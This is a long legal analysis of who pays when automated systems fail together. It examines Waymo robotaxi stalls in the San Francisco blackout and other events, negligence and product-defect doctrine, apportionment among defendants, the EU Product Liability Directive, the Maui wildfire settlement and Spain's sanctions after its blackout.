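The warnings before December 2025 were public, and some were close to what happened. San Francisco's fire chief and other officials presented theirs to the state commission in August 2023. In *CPUC Status Conference*, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) reported almost 600 incidents involving driverless cars and about 50 written fire department reports of interference that year. They complained that exchanges between cars and remote advisers took too long, and listed signal outages among the events in which cars had to respond promptly to traffic officers. They pointed out that an officer directing traffic can't safely leave the intersection to talk to an adviser about one car.

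Those complaints covered both Waymo and its rival Cruise, and they were not about an overloaded helpdesk. Waymo attended the same meeting and reported that it had trained more than 900 of the city's police and firefighters. But it could not later claim to be unaware of complaints about slow remote help.

In December 2024 the Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee (2024), which advised the US Department of Transportation, came closer to predicting what went wrong in the San Francisco blackout. *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (Smith, 2026) quotes its warning about driverless cars that handle broken signals badly and stop in hazardous places because a power cut or heavy phone use has slowed contact with human advisers. The committee also recommended emergency plans and scenario exercises, as Smith noted the day after the blackout. It had expected the network to cause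 the delays, whereas Waymo attributes them to a queue for staff. A company that had planned for slow answers would have been better prepared for both problems.

The most specific warning came from two law professors, Smith and Matthew Wansley, who called for emergency planning that covered overwhelmed remote assistants, lost communications and roads blocked by driverless cars. Their article, *Regulating Robotaxis* (Smith and Wansley 2026), came out after the blackout, but Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, dates a draft to 12 October 2025. A draft law article that appeared ten weeks before the blackout is weak evidence of what Waymo knew, and it left the company little time to act.

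Waymo wrote that it had introduced its confirmation rule in the early days of the service and was changing it "to match our current scale". Each added car could send more requests to the helpdesk, so a careful company would have reviewed the rule as the fleet grew. Smith thinks Waymo had designed for single broken signals and had not considered somewhat wider failures. Waymo has not put it that bluntly. Its own records would be much better evidence, and its internal tests might show otherwise.

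Waymo also has a reasonable case. It can cite the 7,000 dark signals its cars crossed and the confirmation rule's record in smaller outages. It also told Smart Cities Dive that most trips under way when the power failed ended successfully. The confirmation rule existed to prevent crashes, so Waymo had not ignored safety to save money. However, the crossings are little evidence of whether Waymo had prepared for many dark signals at once.

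On the published evidence, Waymo would struggle to persuade a court that the general danger was unforeseeable. It could better argue that it did not breach its duty of care, because a reasonable company might have thought a bigger helpdesk was not worth the money. That argument is weaker for cheaper precautions, such as the surge alarm and the regional blackout setting that Waymo added within weeks.

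A victim may be unable to use those repairs to prove negligence, because California doesn't allow precautions taken after an accident as evidence of it. The rule is meant to keep companies from delaying repairs for fear of lawsuits. The victim could still try to prove by other means that the same precautions had been available earlier.

### Stalls with more warning

After the San Francisco blackout in December, Waymo could no longer call a mass stall of its robotaxis unprecedented. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, called the blackout "a shot across the bow" in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* and warned that an earthquake would be worse.

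On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in gridlock after a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that several ran out of charge and that crews had to tow them away. Getting stuck in traffic is not careless in itself, since human drivers were stuck too. It is harder to excuse sending cars into a scheduled event without enough charge to get through a long jam. The blackout had already shown how much trouble immobile cars could cause in a jam, although it was not a specific warning about batteries.

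Waymo's conduct is easier to defend in the flooding of 18 November 2026. The company tracked the storm for hours, scaled back its operations and then suspended the service shortly after 11 am (Focal News, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets*, 2026). Even so, one car blocked traffic at a flooded intersection on Oak Street, and another was disabled on Bayshore Boulevard (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). Campbell also reports that several cars caused jams (*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

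Flooding was foreseeable because Waymo had faced the risk before. It suspended its San Francisco service for a flash flood warning days after the blackout, as KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reports. In May an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in Atlanta and stayed there for about an hour (Quartz, 2026). But negligence law requires only reasonable care. A jury would have to decide whether reducing the fleet was enough or whether, given the forecast, Waymo should have stopped it sooner.

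Five days later Waymo was more cautious. It suspended the service at 4 am on Monday 23 November, a day before the next storm was due, according to KJLH's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Suspending service may not always be the safe choice, because if many people come to depend on robotaxis, withdrawing them before a flood could strand people who need to leave. Smith and Wansley propose requiring companies to maintain enough cars for emergencies, which would sometimes mean continuing service.

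### When stopping is the careless choice

Engineers usually want a machine to stop when it can't handle a situation. SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines levels of automated driving, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that a car enters to reduce the risk of a crash when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. Smith has argued for four years that the standard needs a minimum requirement for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He thinks a car that pauses in a lane of moving traffic where a human driver would not still depends on somebody to rescue it, and arguably should not count as able to drive without a human on standby.

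Stopping protects the passenger and moves some of the risk onto other people. Suppose asking for confirmation prevents one $10 million crash per million requests. Each request is then worth $10. On a normal day, a car waits 30 seconds and delays three people behind it. If people's time is worth $20 an hour, the wait costs 50 cents, so asking is sensible.

In a blackout, the same car waits 20 minutes and delays 30 people, which costs $200. Even if dark streets make each request five times as valuable, it is worth only $50. The rule is therefore careful on a normal day but wasteful in a blackout, even without counting the delay to the ambulance behind the car. These figures are invented, but they show why a company has to judge such a rule by its effect across the whole fleet. Waymo could also have shortened the wait or taken cars off the road earlier, so the example does not show that the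 cars should have gone ahead blindly.

Traffic law already limits how far a driver may put a passenger's safety ahead of other people's. Nicholson and colleagues cite California rules that require drivers to yield to emergency vehicles with lights and sirens and prohibit stopping in an intersection. A human driver who fails to yield pays a $490 fine. According to Axios, the head of the federal road-safety regulator has said that people who impede emergency crews can go to jail.

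In California, breaking a safety law creates a presumption of negligence, which a defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done. The ban on stopping in intersections has an exception for avoiding a conflict with other traffic. That exception could cover a Waymo car that stopped briefly to avoid a collision, but hardly one waiting in a queue.

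Stopping is also less harmful when people nearby can move the machine. After a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance, but police trained for the situation moved it without much delay, according to LegalReader's *Robotaxi Malfunctions are Raising Safety Concerns* (2026). A company that makes its cars easy to move has a stronger case that stopping them was reasonable.

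A power plant that disconnects to save its equipment makes a similar trade-off. Spain's rules fixed the voltage up to which plants had to stay connected. An owner whose relay tripped below that voltage protected its own equipment and shifted the risk to everyone else, which is good evidence of fault. An owner who complied has a strong defence, although following the rules does not always prove reasonable care. Waymo had no equivalent rule for how long a car could block a street while it waited.

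An operator who reasonably protects its own property can still owe compensation for the damage this causes. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation*, decided in Minnesota in 1910, a ship's crew kept it tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the ship battered the dock. The court found that staying was sensible but made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage. Courts would probably resist extending this rule to a power plant's owner whose relay protects the plant by harming the grid, because the ship struck somebody else's property, whereas the plant only stopped supporting the grid.

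### To whom does an operator owe a duty?

People and companies generally owe a duty of care to anyone whom their actions put at risk of physical injury, including strangers. The patient in the late ambulance had no contract with Waymo and would not need one. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, people are liable if they negligently prevent others from giving aid that they have reason to know about and that someone needs to avoid physical harm. An ambulance's siren makes the need obvious. The patient would still have to prove that the delay made the injury worse.

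Blackout victims have a harder time suing a power company. During New York's 1977 blackout, 77-year-old Julius Strauss fell on the dark basement stairs of his apartment building while going to fetch water. Consolidated Edison supplied power to his apartment under a contract with him, but to the stairs under a contract with his landlord. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court ruled that the utility owed him no duty of care on the stairs, even though a jury in another case had found it grossly negligent.

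The court feared that such claims would expose the utility to crushing liability to millions of people. A dissenting judge replied that the utility had not shown the claims would ruin it, and that it could spread the cost among its customers. The dissent has a point, because a limit based on who signed the electricity contract has nothing to do with who was careless. But limiting damages would be the legislature's job, and the court could do it only crudely.

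The same issue arose after Winter Storm Uri, in a market that divides electricity supply among many companies. Millions of Texans lost power in freezing weather, and more than 200 people died. Many victims and their families sued.

| Defendant | Role in the storm | What Texas courts decided |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT, the grid operator | Ordered power cuts to prevent a total collapse | State supreme court, 2023: immune from the lawsuits |
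| Power generators | Many plants failed in the cold | Houston appeals court, 2023: no duty to retail customers to keep supplying the grid |
| Network utilities | Carried out the cuts | State supreme court, 2025: nuisance claims dismissed; customers may try again to plead gross negligence |

After the June 2025 ruling, gross negligence was the main claim still available against the network utilities. In Texas, this requires showing that the defendant knew of an extreme risk and consciously disregarded it, and the utilities can reply that they were following ERCOT's orders. The generators' victory is more troubling for joint failures. It rested partly on how the state had split up its electricity industry, so that generators sell into a wholesale market and never deal with households. If courts elsewhere agreed, customers could prove that three plants with bad settings had caused a collapse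 and still lose because none of the owners owed them a legal duty.

### Losses that are only money

Most of the harm in a long blackout is lost business, and negligence law usually gives no compensation for purely financial loss. A shopkeeper whose freezer breaks can claim for the damaged property and the income lost because of it, but generally not for a day's trade lost because customers couldn't get to the shop. California's supreme court applied this rule in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), holding that local businesses could not recover in negligence for income they lost after a gas leak drove thousands of residents out of a Los Angeles suburb.

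The main argument for the rule is that financial losses spread without an obvious end, from the shop to its suppliers and then to their suppliers. But the rule also excuses the kind of damage that interacting systems tend to cause. A robotaxi operator may have to pay for a delivery van that its car dents, but owe nothing to the owners of a thousand vans stuck behind it. Similarly, in *Koch*, New York City could not recover its extra spending on police and firefighters during the blackout, because courts generally treat such costs as a normal part of government.

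Businesses can protect themselves by contract, if they have one with the company that failed. On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed millions of computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike replied that its contract with Delta limited its liability to a few million dollars.

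To get around that limit, Delta alleged gross negligence and computer trespass. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let both claims proceed, without deciding whether CrowdStrike was at fault. She noted Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. Delta was also unusually well placed to sue because it was a direct customer. A hotel left empty by the cancelled flights had no contract with CrowdStrike and would face the ordinary bar on recovering financial losses.

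### A careless company or a defective design?

A victim can also argue that the machine's design was defective. Unlike a negligence claim, a design-defect claim is about the product rather than the company's conduct. Under the California case *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a victim who shows that a product's design caused the injury can make the manufacturer prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Bystanders as well as buyers can sue.

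In the San Francisco case, the alleged defect would be that the car keeps requesting confirmation when nobody is free to answer. The victim could cite Waymo's later repair as a better design. The California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's ban on using later repairs as evidence does not apply to strict liability for defective products. A design-defect claim would therefore offer both a lighter burden of proof and access to the best evidence.

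But Waymo may not have supplied a product. Its passengers buy a ride, and courts usually reserve strict liability for companies that sell or lease goods. The size of the helpdesk and the decision to keep cars on the road until 5:55 pm are also parts of a service. A single negligence claim can cover the software, the staffing and the decision to keep operating. This fits well with Smith's view that the company is the driver, acting through both its software and its remote staff.

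Scholars disagree partly because they have different machines in mind. Much of the older work concerns self-driving cars and medical devices, which do one job and resemble ordinary products. Catherine Sharkey, for example, argues for product liability in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024). In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for general-purpose AI models because it is flexible enough to cover their many uses and gives more weight to benefits to the wider public.

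Ramakrishnan would also let a victim's case reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model is clearly less safe than people may legitimately expect. This would help more when one agent does something outrageous than when machines fail jointly but each behaved acceptably by itself.

The two sides also disagree about what companies will do in response. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. For example, if Waymo had simulated a citywide blackout and predicted the queue at its helpdesk, the study would have been valuable to the public, but it would also have been the best evidence against the company if it had then done nothing. A design-defect claim depends less on what the company knew, so avoiding such a study would protect the company less.

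Under product law, American courts usually excuse the maker of a sound component when somebody else builds it into a dangerous product. Srinivasan argues that this rule assumes the combination of parts is fixed, whereas an AI agent may choose its partners while working. The company behind that agent might then count as the assembler of a combination that nobody at the company had seen.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive partly solves this. It covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with the one in question. Liability still requires a defective product, and the directive does not cover purely financial loss.

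A well-advised victim would plead both negligence and design defect. Negligence is usually the better fit for failures like the one in San Francisco, because the mistake was running many machines with too little support. Design-defect law fits better when one change to a machine would have made it safe alongside others, as when an inverter's factory setting makes it trip too early.

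## How do courts divide a loss that has many causes?

After a victim proves that several companies were careless, a court must still decide how much each must pay and who covers the share of any that is bankrupt. Courts first consider whether each company caused a separate part of the harm, because a company that caused only part of it should not pay for the rest.

### Harm that courts can split

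Harm is divisible if the evidence shows which part of it each wrongdoer caused. Schachtman Law's *Avoiding Apportionment in Favor of Joint & Several Liabilities* quotes the older American rule, under which courts divide damages if the harms are distinct or if there is a reasonable basis for estimating each cause's contribution to a single harm. In a standard example, two owners' cattle trample a farmer's crop. A court can divide the damage by how many cattle each owner had, because each extra cow adds about the same amount of damage.

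In the example of the three plants, losing 900 MW did no harm, but losing 1,100 MW blacked out everyone. Unlike damage to a field of crops, that blackout is indivisible, even though the lost megawatts can be counted. A Shapley value divides the bill for the blackout, but it doesn't identify any part of the blackout that plant A caused by itself.

A harm can be partly divisible when its causes take effect at different times. Suppose a careless grid operator causes a ten-hour blackout, and a badly tested program then bungles the restart and keeps one district dark for six more hours. The district loses $1 million an hour. The operator alone caused the first $10 million. The operator and the program's maker both caused the last $6 million, because without the blackout there would have been nothing to restart.

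Under the apportionment volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a court separates the $10 million loss for which only the operator is responsible from the $6 million loss of the last six hours before anyone assigns percentages. If the jury then splits responsibility for the last six hours equally, the operator owes $13 million and the program's maker owes $3 million. Splitting the whole $16 million equally would charge the maker an extra $5 million for hours in which its program had done nothing wrong. A defendant who wants such a division usually has to supply the evidence for it, which gives companies another reason to keep good logs.

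### One loss and a bankrupt generator

Suppose a disaster causes an indivisible loss of $100 million. A jury assigns 40 per cent of the responsibility to a grid operator, 30 per cent to a power generator, 20 per cent to a driverless fleet and 10 per cent to the city. The victims did nothing wrong. The generator is insolvent and pays nothing.

Under several liability, each party pays only its own share. The victims collect $70 million and lose $30 million.

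Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the whole loss from any one liable party. Pennsylvania's courts have long let a victim pursue one wrongdoer for the entire judgment, according to *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment* (2000), though the victim cannot collect twice. If the victims collect $100 million from the grid operator, it can claim contribution, meaning reimbursement from the other wrongdoers for their shares. It recovers $20 million from the fleet and $10 million from the city but nothing from the generator, so it bears $70 million. If the victims had collected from the city instead, the city would have borne $40 million, four times its share.

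Reallocation stops the result from depending on whom the victims happened to pursue. The solvent parties divide the missing $30 million in proportion to their own shares:

payment = total loss × party's share ÷ combined shares of the solvent parties

The operator pays 100 × 40 ÷ 70, or about $57.1 million. The fleet pays $28.6 million and the city $14.3 million. If the victims had been partly at fault, they would also bear part of the shortfall under the *Restatement*'s version.

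Critics of joint liability ask why the fleet should pay an extra $8.6 million because a company it may never have dealt with went bankrupt. They often cite *Walt Disney World v. Wood*, a 1987 Florida case in which a man rammed his fiancée's car on a racing ride at the park. The jury found him 85 per cent responsible, her 14 per cent and Disney 1 per cent, and Disney had to pay 86 per cent of her $75,000 loss.

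Supporters answer that somebody has to bear the shortfall, and that it should not be people who did nothing wrong. Their better argument, especially for emergent failures, is that a 20 per cent share of responsibility does not mean the fleet caused a fifth of the harm. If the disaster would not have happened without both the fleet's mistake and the others', the fleet is a but-for cause of all $100 million. Its percentage only compares it with the other parties at fault, and would fall if there were a fifth careless party, even if the fleet's conduct stayed the same.

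### Mixed systems and an immune city

American states disagree so much about these rules that the *Restatement* sets out joint liability, several liability and three mixtures of the two as alternatives, without recommending one.

One mixture makes a defendant jointly liable only if its share of responsibility passes a threshold, which in Texas is generally 50 per cent. None of the four parties in the example has a share that large, so the victims lose $30 million, just as they would under several liability. A threshold makes sense when there is one main culprit and a few minor ones. When many systems fail together, responsibility may be spread so widely that no defendant passes the threshold, and the victims then lose whatever bankrupt defendants cannot pay.

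California divides liability by type of loss. Under section 1431.2 of its Civil Code, defendants are jointly liable for economic damages, such as medical bills, lost earnings and repairs, but each pays only its own share of non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain and emotional distress. Voters limited joint liability in this way in 1986. According to section 1431.1, they believed the "deep pocket rule" threatened local governments with bankruptcy and drew wealthy defendants into lawsuits with little evidence that they were at fault.

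If $60 million of the example's loss is economic, the victims collect all of it from the solvent parties. They collect only 70 per cent of the other $40 million, which is non-economic, so $12 million goes unpaid. A person who died without dependants or large medical bills may leave mostly non-economic losses, so this mixed rule protects some families much less than others.

The table shows the results in millions of dollars. The California row is based on the assumption that the solvent parties share the generator's part of the economic loss proportionally.

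| Rule | Operator pays | Fleet pays | City pays | Victims lose | Victims lose if the city is immune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 40 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Joint liability, victims collect from the operator, no reallocation | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint liability with reallocation | 57.1 | 28.6 | 14.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint liability only above 50 per cent | 40 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
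| California | 50.3 | 25.1 | 12.6 | 12 | 16 |

The last column matters because the law often shields governments from lawsuits. If the city is immune and the law reallocates both its share and the generator's, the operator pays $66.7 million and the fleet $33.3 million. Under several liability, the victims lose the city's $10 million as well as the generator's $30 million.

Those figures depend on the jury being allowed to assign a percentage to a party that nobody can sue. In *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992), the California Supreme Court allowed this for an injured worker's employer, which was immune under the workers' compensation system. The manufacturer of the machine that injured the worker therefore paid only its own share of the non-economic damages. Five years later, in *Richards v. Owens-Illinois*, the same court refused to allow a percentage for tobacco companies, because selling cigarettes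 was not a legal wrong under a statute then in force.

If the law treated the city like the tobacco companies, its 10 per cent share would disappear and the other three shares would grow to 44.4, 33.3 and 22.2 per cent. Under several liability, the victims would then lose $33.3 million instead of $40 million. They would recover more if the law declared the city blameless than if it declared it at fault but immune, which is hard to justify.

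Settlements before trial raise a similar problem. Suppose the fleet settles for $10 million, half its share. In California, the amount the other parties owe for economic damages falls only by the part of the settlement that represents economic loss. If that part matches the example's 60 per cent, they owe $6 million less. The *Restatement* would instead subtract the fleet's full share, and the victims would absorb the difference. For economic damages, California's method protects victims who settle for too little but passes the shortfall to the remaining defendants, so its courts check that a settlement was made in good faith.

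### Where does 40 per cent come from?

The calculation is exact, but it relies on inexact percentages. Under the *Restatement*, the jury or judge sets them by weighing the nature of each party's conduct and the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. The nature of the conduct includes whether the party knew of the risk, ignored it or intended the harm. The *Restatement* does not set a weight for either factor, and a jury can usually announce its percentages without giving reasons.

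Courts can still apply the factor about conduct when machines fail, provided they look at the people behind the machines, since a relay cannot be indifferent to a risk. An owner who knowingly set a relay below the required voltage behaved worse than one who followed the maker's mistaken instructions, even if both relays tripped at the same moment.

The causal factor is much less helpful. When the three plants trip independently, plant A accounts for 20 per cent of the lost power but has a Shapley share of one third, and the *Restatement* does not specify which figure better represents the strength of a causal connection. One jury could choose 20 per cent and another 33 per cent without either making a legal mistake.

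Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that courts can often apply ordinary law without seeing inside an AI system, by asking whether a company behaved reasonably or whether a design was defective. This is persuasive for deciding whether one company is liable. To divide a loss by percentage, however, a court must compare several companies, and Srinivasan points out that missing records leave it with no evidence for that comparison.

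Missing records hurt victims less under joint liability, because victims can collect in full and leave the defendants, who probably hold whatever logs exist, to argue about percentages. Under several liability, victims lose money when nobody can prove a defendant's percentage.

Companies can also agree on their shares before anything goes wrong. Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* describes a draft statement on English law by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts. According to the taskforce, warranties, indemnities and limits in contracts typically determine how much of a loss a company can pass up its supply chain. Such terms are useful between a driverless fleet and its software supplier, but much less useful between a fleet and a power company, because their only contract may be for the electricity that charges the cars.

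### Europe's new rules for defective products

The European Union has chosen joint liability for harm from defective products. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a product liability law from 1985, extends this to software from 9 December 2026. Manufacturers have to pay for harm from a defective product even if they took all reasonable care.

The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May. Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring one under the new law. An AI model that its maker updates often could therefore soon come under the new law, while a relay could stay under the old rules for decades.

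The directive counts a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, which could matter for robotaxis. An American court might decide that Waymo sells rides and has not supplied a product. A company that builds its own driving software and puts it into commercial service in Europe would have more trouble making that argument. The directive exempts free and open-source software, but only if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

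Electricity is a product too, as it was under the old directive. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that a French network company counted as a producer of electricity because it changed the voltage before delivery. A household whose appliances burn out in a voltage surge might therefore have a claim for defective electricity. The claim is weaker if the household only loses power, because no defective electricity reached it.

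Two of the directive's rules would change the $100 million example. Companies liable under the directive for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and none can pay a victim less on the ground that a third party also contributed to the damage. Suppose the fleet's software was defective, the defect was a cause of the whole disaster, and the directive covers all the losses. The victims could collect $100 million from the fleet, regardless of what the operator, the generator and the city had done. Only the victims' own fault could reduce that sum, and no contract could limit it.

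The fleet could then try to recover money from the others, but the amount would depend on national law. The fleet might also have signed away its claim against a supplier. The directive lets a manufacturer waive such claims against a small software company, though the victims could still sue that company.

Under the directive, a contributor to a joint failure is liable only if its product was defective. Inverters on the same grid should count as products that people can be expected to use together, so a court would have to consider their foreseeable effects on one another. A taxi and a substation are not used together in any ordinary sense, so a victim would do better to argue that people are entitled to expect a taxi not to block an ambulance.

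A relay could be defective because of a dangerous factory setting, but not because of a bad setting chosen by the plant's owner. A manufacturer is also not liable if the defect resulted from obeying the law. A later update does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective, so a European victim could not rely on a repair like Waymo's alone to prove a defect.

### Evidence that a company must hand over

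A victim who presents a plausible claim in court can request relevant evidence that the defendant holds. The request must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can order the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form. Judges must consider trade secrets, but they can protect them by restricting who sees them instead of refusing the request.

Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. The directive helps them with presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut.

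| What has to be shown | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the harm | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
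| Proof is excessively difficult, even after disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

The presumption about disclosure would probably have mattered most in a case like San Francisco's. Waymo withheld its staffing ratio from the city's supervisors. If it withheld the ratio from a European court that had ordered its disclosure, the court would presume that its cars were defective. The duty to disclose exists only within a lawsuit, so it would not help supervisors or journalists get the ratio.

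The presumption about malfunctions is easier to apply to a crash than to an emergent failure. A car that sits at an intersection for 20 minutes seems to have malfunctioned, but its maker can argue that it was waiting for an answer, as designed.

The directive also does not define a causal link. If defective inverters from three makers tripped independently, like the three plants, each maker could try to rebut the presumption of causation by showing that the collapse would have happened without its product. National rules about multiple causes would still determine whether that rebuttal succeeds.

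### Losses and countries left out

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or lost data. A claimant can recover financial losses that follow from such damage, such as wages lost because of an injury, but not financial losses that occur without it. The directive also excludes property and data used only for work.

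After a blackout caused by defective inverters, a family could use the directive to claim for a ruined freezer at home, but a restaurant could not use it to claim for its own freezer or a lost evening's trade. The old law made victims bear the first €500 of property damage. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that this deduction is being abolished, which could matter after a blackout because many households lose less than that.

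Many countries have been slow to write the directive into national law. In the summer of 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known public progress. Those five included Spain and Portugal, where the power failed in April 2025. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and Austria had a draft but no government bill before parliament as of 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

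If a country has not adopted the directive, a victim there generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to sue the state for adopting it late. Rules may also differ among countries that have acted. The directive is meant to prevent national rules from being stricter or more lenient than its own, but Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals may make it easier for victims to show that proof is excessively difficult.

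The EU also abandoned a companion law that would have been more useful for claims that an operator was at fault. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped victims get evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. A European claim that a fleet had too few remote staff, or stayed on the road too long, therefore still depends mainly on national negligence law.

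### The $4 billion bargain after the Maui fires

Parties to a large disaster often settle before a jury sets any percentages of fault. Wildfires in August 2023 destroyed the town of Lahaina on Maui and killed more than 100 people. A year later, seven defendants agreed to pay $4.037 billion to resolve all the injury and damage claims (Office of the Governor of Hawaiʻi, *Governor Green Announces $4 Billion Global Settlement in Principle*, 2024). The table's figures for the largest contributions come from Caires (*State confirms its $800M contribution to $4B Maui wildfire settlement*, 2025) and Claims Journal (2025), and its last row is the rest of the total.

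| Defendant | Payment | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaiian Electric, the power company | $1.99 billion | 49% |
| Kamehameha Schools, a landowner | $872.5 million | 22% |
| State of Hawaiʻi | $807.5 million | 20% |
| Maui County, West Maui Land Company, Hawaiian Telcom and Charter/Spectrum | About $367 million | 9% |

Three mediators proposed the defendants' shares in the last column, according to Hawaiian Electric Industries' *Class Settlement Agreement* (2024). They considered the facts of the case and each defendant's possible losses at trial, insurance and ability to pay. Nobody found that the power company was about half responsible. The defendants admitted no wrongdoing, and the state and county kept any immunity they had. Some of the claims, such as those for abnormally dangerous activity, did not require proof of carelessness.

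The power company's ability to pay seems to have mattered a great deal. In The Center Square's *Details of $4 billion Maui fire settlement emerging*, Jerry Singleton, a lawyer for more than 1,900 victims, said that the company's contribution should have been higher but appeared to be the most it could afford. He believed that bankruptcy would have delayed payment by years without producing more money. The article also reports that, outside the main settlement, the state agreed to support the education projects and land development of Kamehameha Schools, another defendant. This support probably made the real cost to Kamehameha Schools lower than its payment.

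A limit on one party's payment also distorts everyone else's percentage. If Hawaiian Electric had been able to pay another $1 billion and the other payments had stayed the same, its share of the total would have risen from 49 to 59 per cent. Kamehameha Schools' share would have fallen from 22 to 17 per cent, even though the fires and the landowner's conduct were the same.

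## How have regulators assigned responsibility after real failures?

The shares in the Maui settlement depended partly on what each defendant could afford. A regulator has the simpler option of penalising each company for breaking a rule, whether or not the breach did any harm, so it does not have to divide a loss. Regulators in Spain, Australia and Great Britain have relied on this option after blackouts, and new rules in California make it easier to use against driverless fleets.

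### Sixty-five cases in Spain

Spain's energy and competition regulator, the CNMC, opened its first cases over the Iberian blackout on 17 April 2026, almost a year after it happened. Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026) reports a "very serious" case against Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's transmission grid, and 19 "serious" ones over plants owned by Endesa, Naturgy, Iberdrola, Repsol and others. A week later the CNMC (2026) announced more cases, some about conduct on days other than the blackout. Most of the new cases alleged the same breaches as the first, according to Ara's *Competition opens new files for infractions similar to those of the blackout*. Each case can take nine to 18 months, depending on its seriousness, so the most serious could last until late 2027.

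The firmest figure is still the 65 cases that Beatriz Corredor, president of Red Eléctrica's parent company Redeia, gave on 18 May 2026 to an inquiry by the Congreso de los Diputados (2026), the lower house of Spain's parliament. In June, Economía Digital's *El relevo de Cani Fernández en la CNMC deja en el aire* (2026) reported €558 million in possible fines. This matches the legal maximum for three very serious cases at €60 million each and 63 serious ones at €6 million each, so it is probably a ceiling rather than a forecast. Renovables Verdes' *The CNMC increases the number of sanctioning proceedings for the electricity blackout* reports around a hundred cases, but the site is a weak source for a figure that the CNMC could easily confirm.

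Only three of the CNMC's cases over the blackout are "very serious", according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). One is against Red Eléctrica for allegedly failing in its duties as grid operator. Another concerns Iberdrola's management of nuclear production, according to Ara's *New disciplinary file for "very serious" offense against Iberdrola* (2026). Renovables Verdes' *Iberdrola under pressure due to the very serious sanctioning proceedings* identifies the plant as Cofrentes. The third is against the company that runs the Almaraz nuclear plant.

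The CNMC said in both April announcements that the cases do not in themselves attribute the blackout to the companies, because the blackout had many causes. Prieto, the CNMC's energy director, said at the May hearing that an open case did not mean a plant had contributed to it, and that some of the plants might not have been running that day.

The CNMC still had to judge how much each breach mattered in order to grade it. Ara reports that it classed the 19 plant cases as "serious" rather than "very serious" because the alleged breaches had not put the security of supply at risk. Yet Corredor told the inquiry that, in the European expert panel's simulations, the blackout would not have happened if every conventional plant had absorbed the reactive power it was supposed to.

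In the example of the three plants that trip independently, one working relay would not have saved the grid, but three would have. A regulator that grades each breach separately may therefore find dozens of moderate violations and no serious one, even if the violations together brought down the grid.

### Charges that only partly match the causes

At the hearing, Badia, a member of parliament, went through the conduct that official reports had criticised and asked Prieto which parts had led to a case. The table lists Prieto's answers.

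| Conduct | Cases by 18 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Conventional plants that controlled voltage too little | Opened, number not given |
| Plants that disconnected too early | Two |
| Plants that cut their available capacity without permission | Two |
| Offers to sell power at abnormal prices | One |
| Plants, local networks and large consumers with the wrong power factor | None |
| The first oscillation, at 12:03 | None, still under investigation |
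| Problems in restoring supply | None, still under investigation |
| Failure to give investigators data | None |

The list of cases matches breaches of the rules more closely than it matches the causes of the blackout. The expert panel's tree of causes included reactors that staff had to switch by hand and a voltage limit set too close to the plants' tripping point, but both were lawful. The cases about unavailable capacity, which are probably the two very serious nuclear ones, may concern something that made little difference. Corredor said that one more plant would not have prevented the blackout while so many others were failing to control voltage. Prieto partly disagreed. She showed a chart of conventional plants in southern Spain that stood idle that day and said that the operator could have started them.

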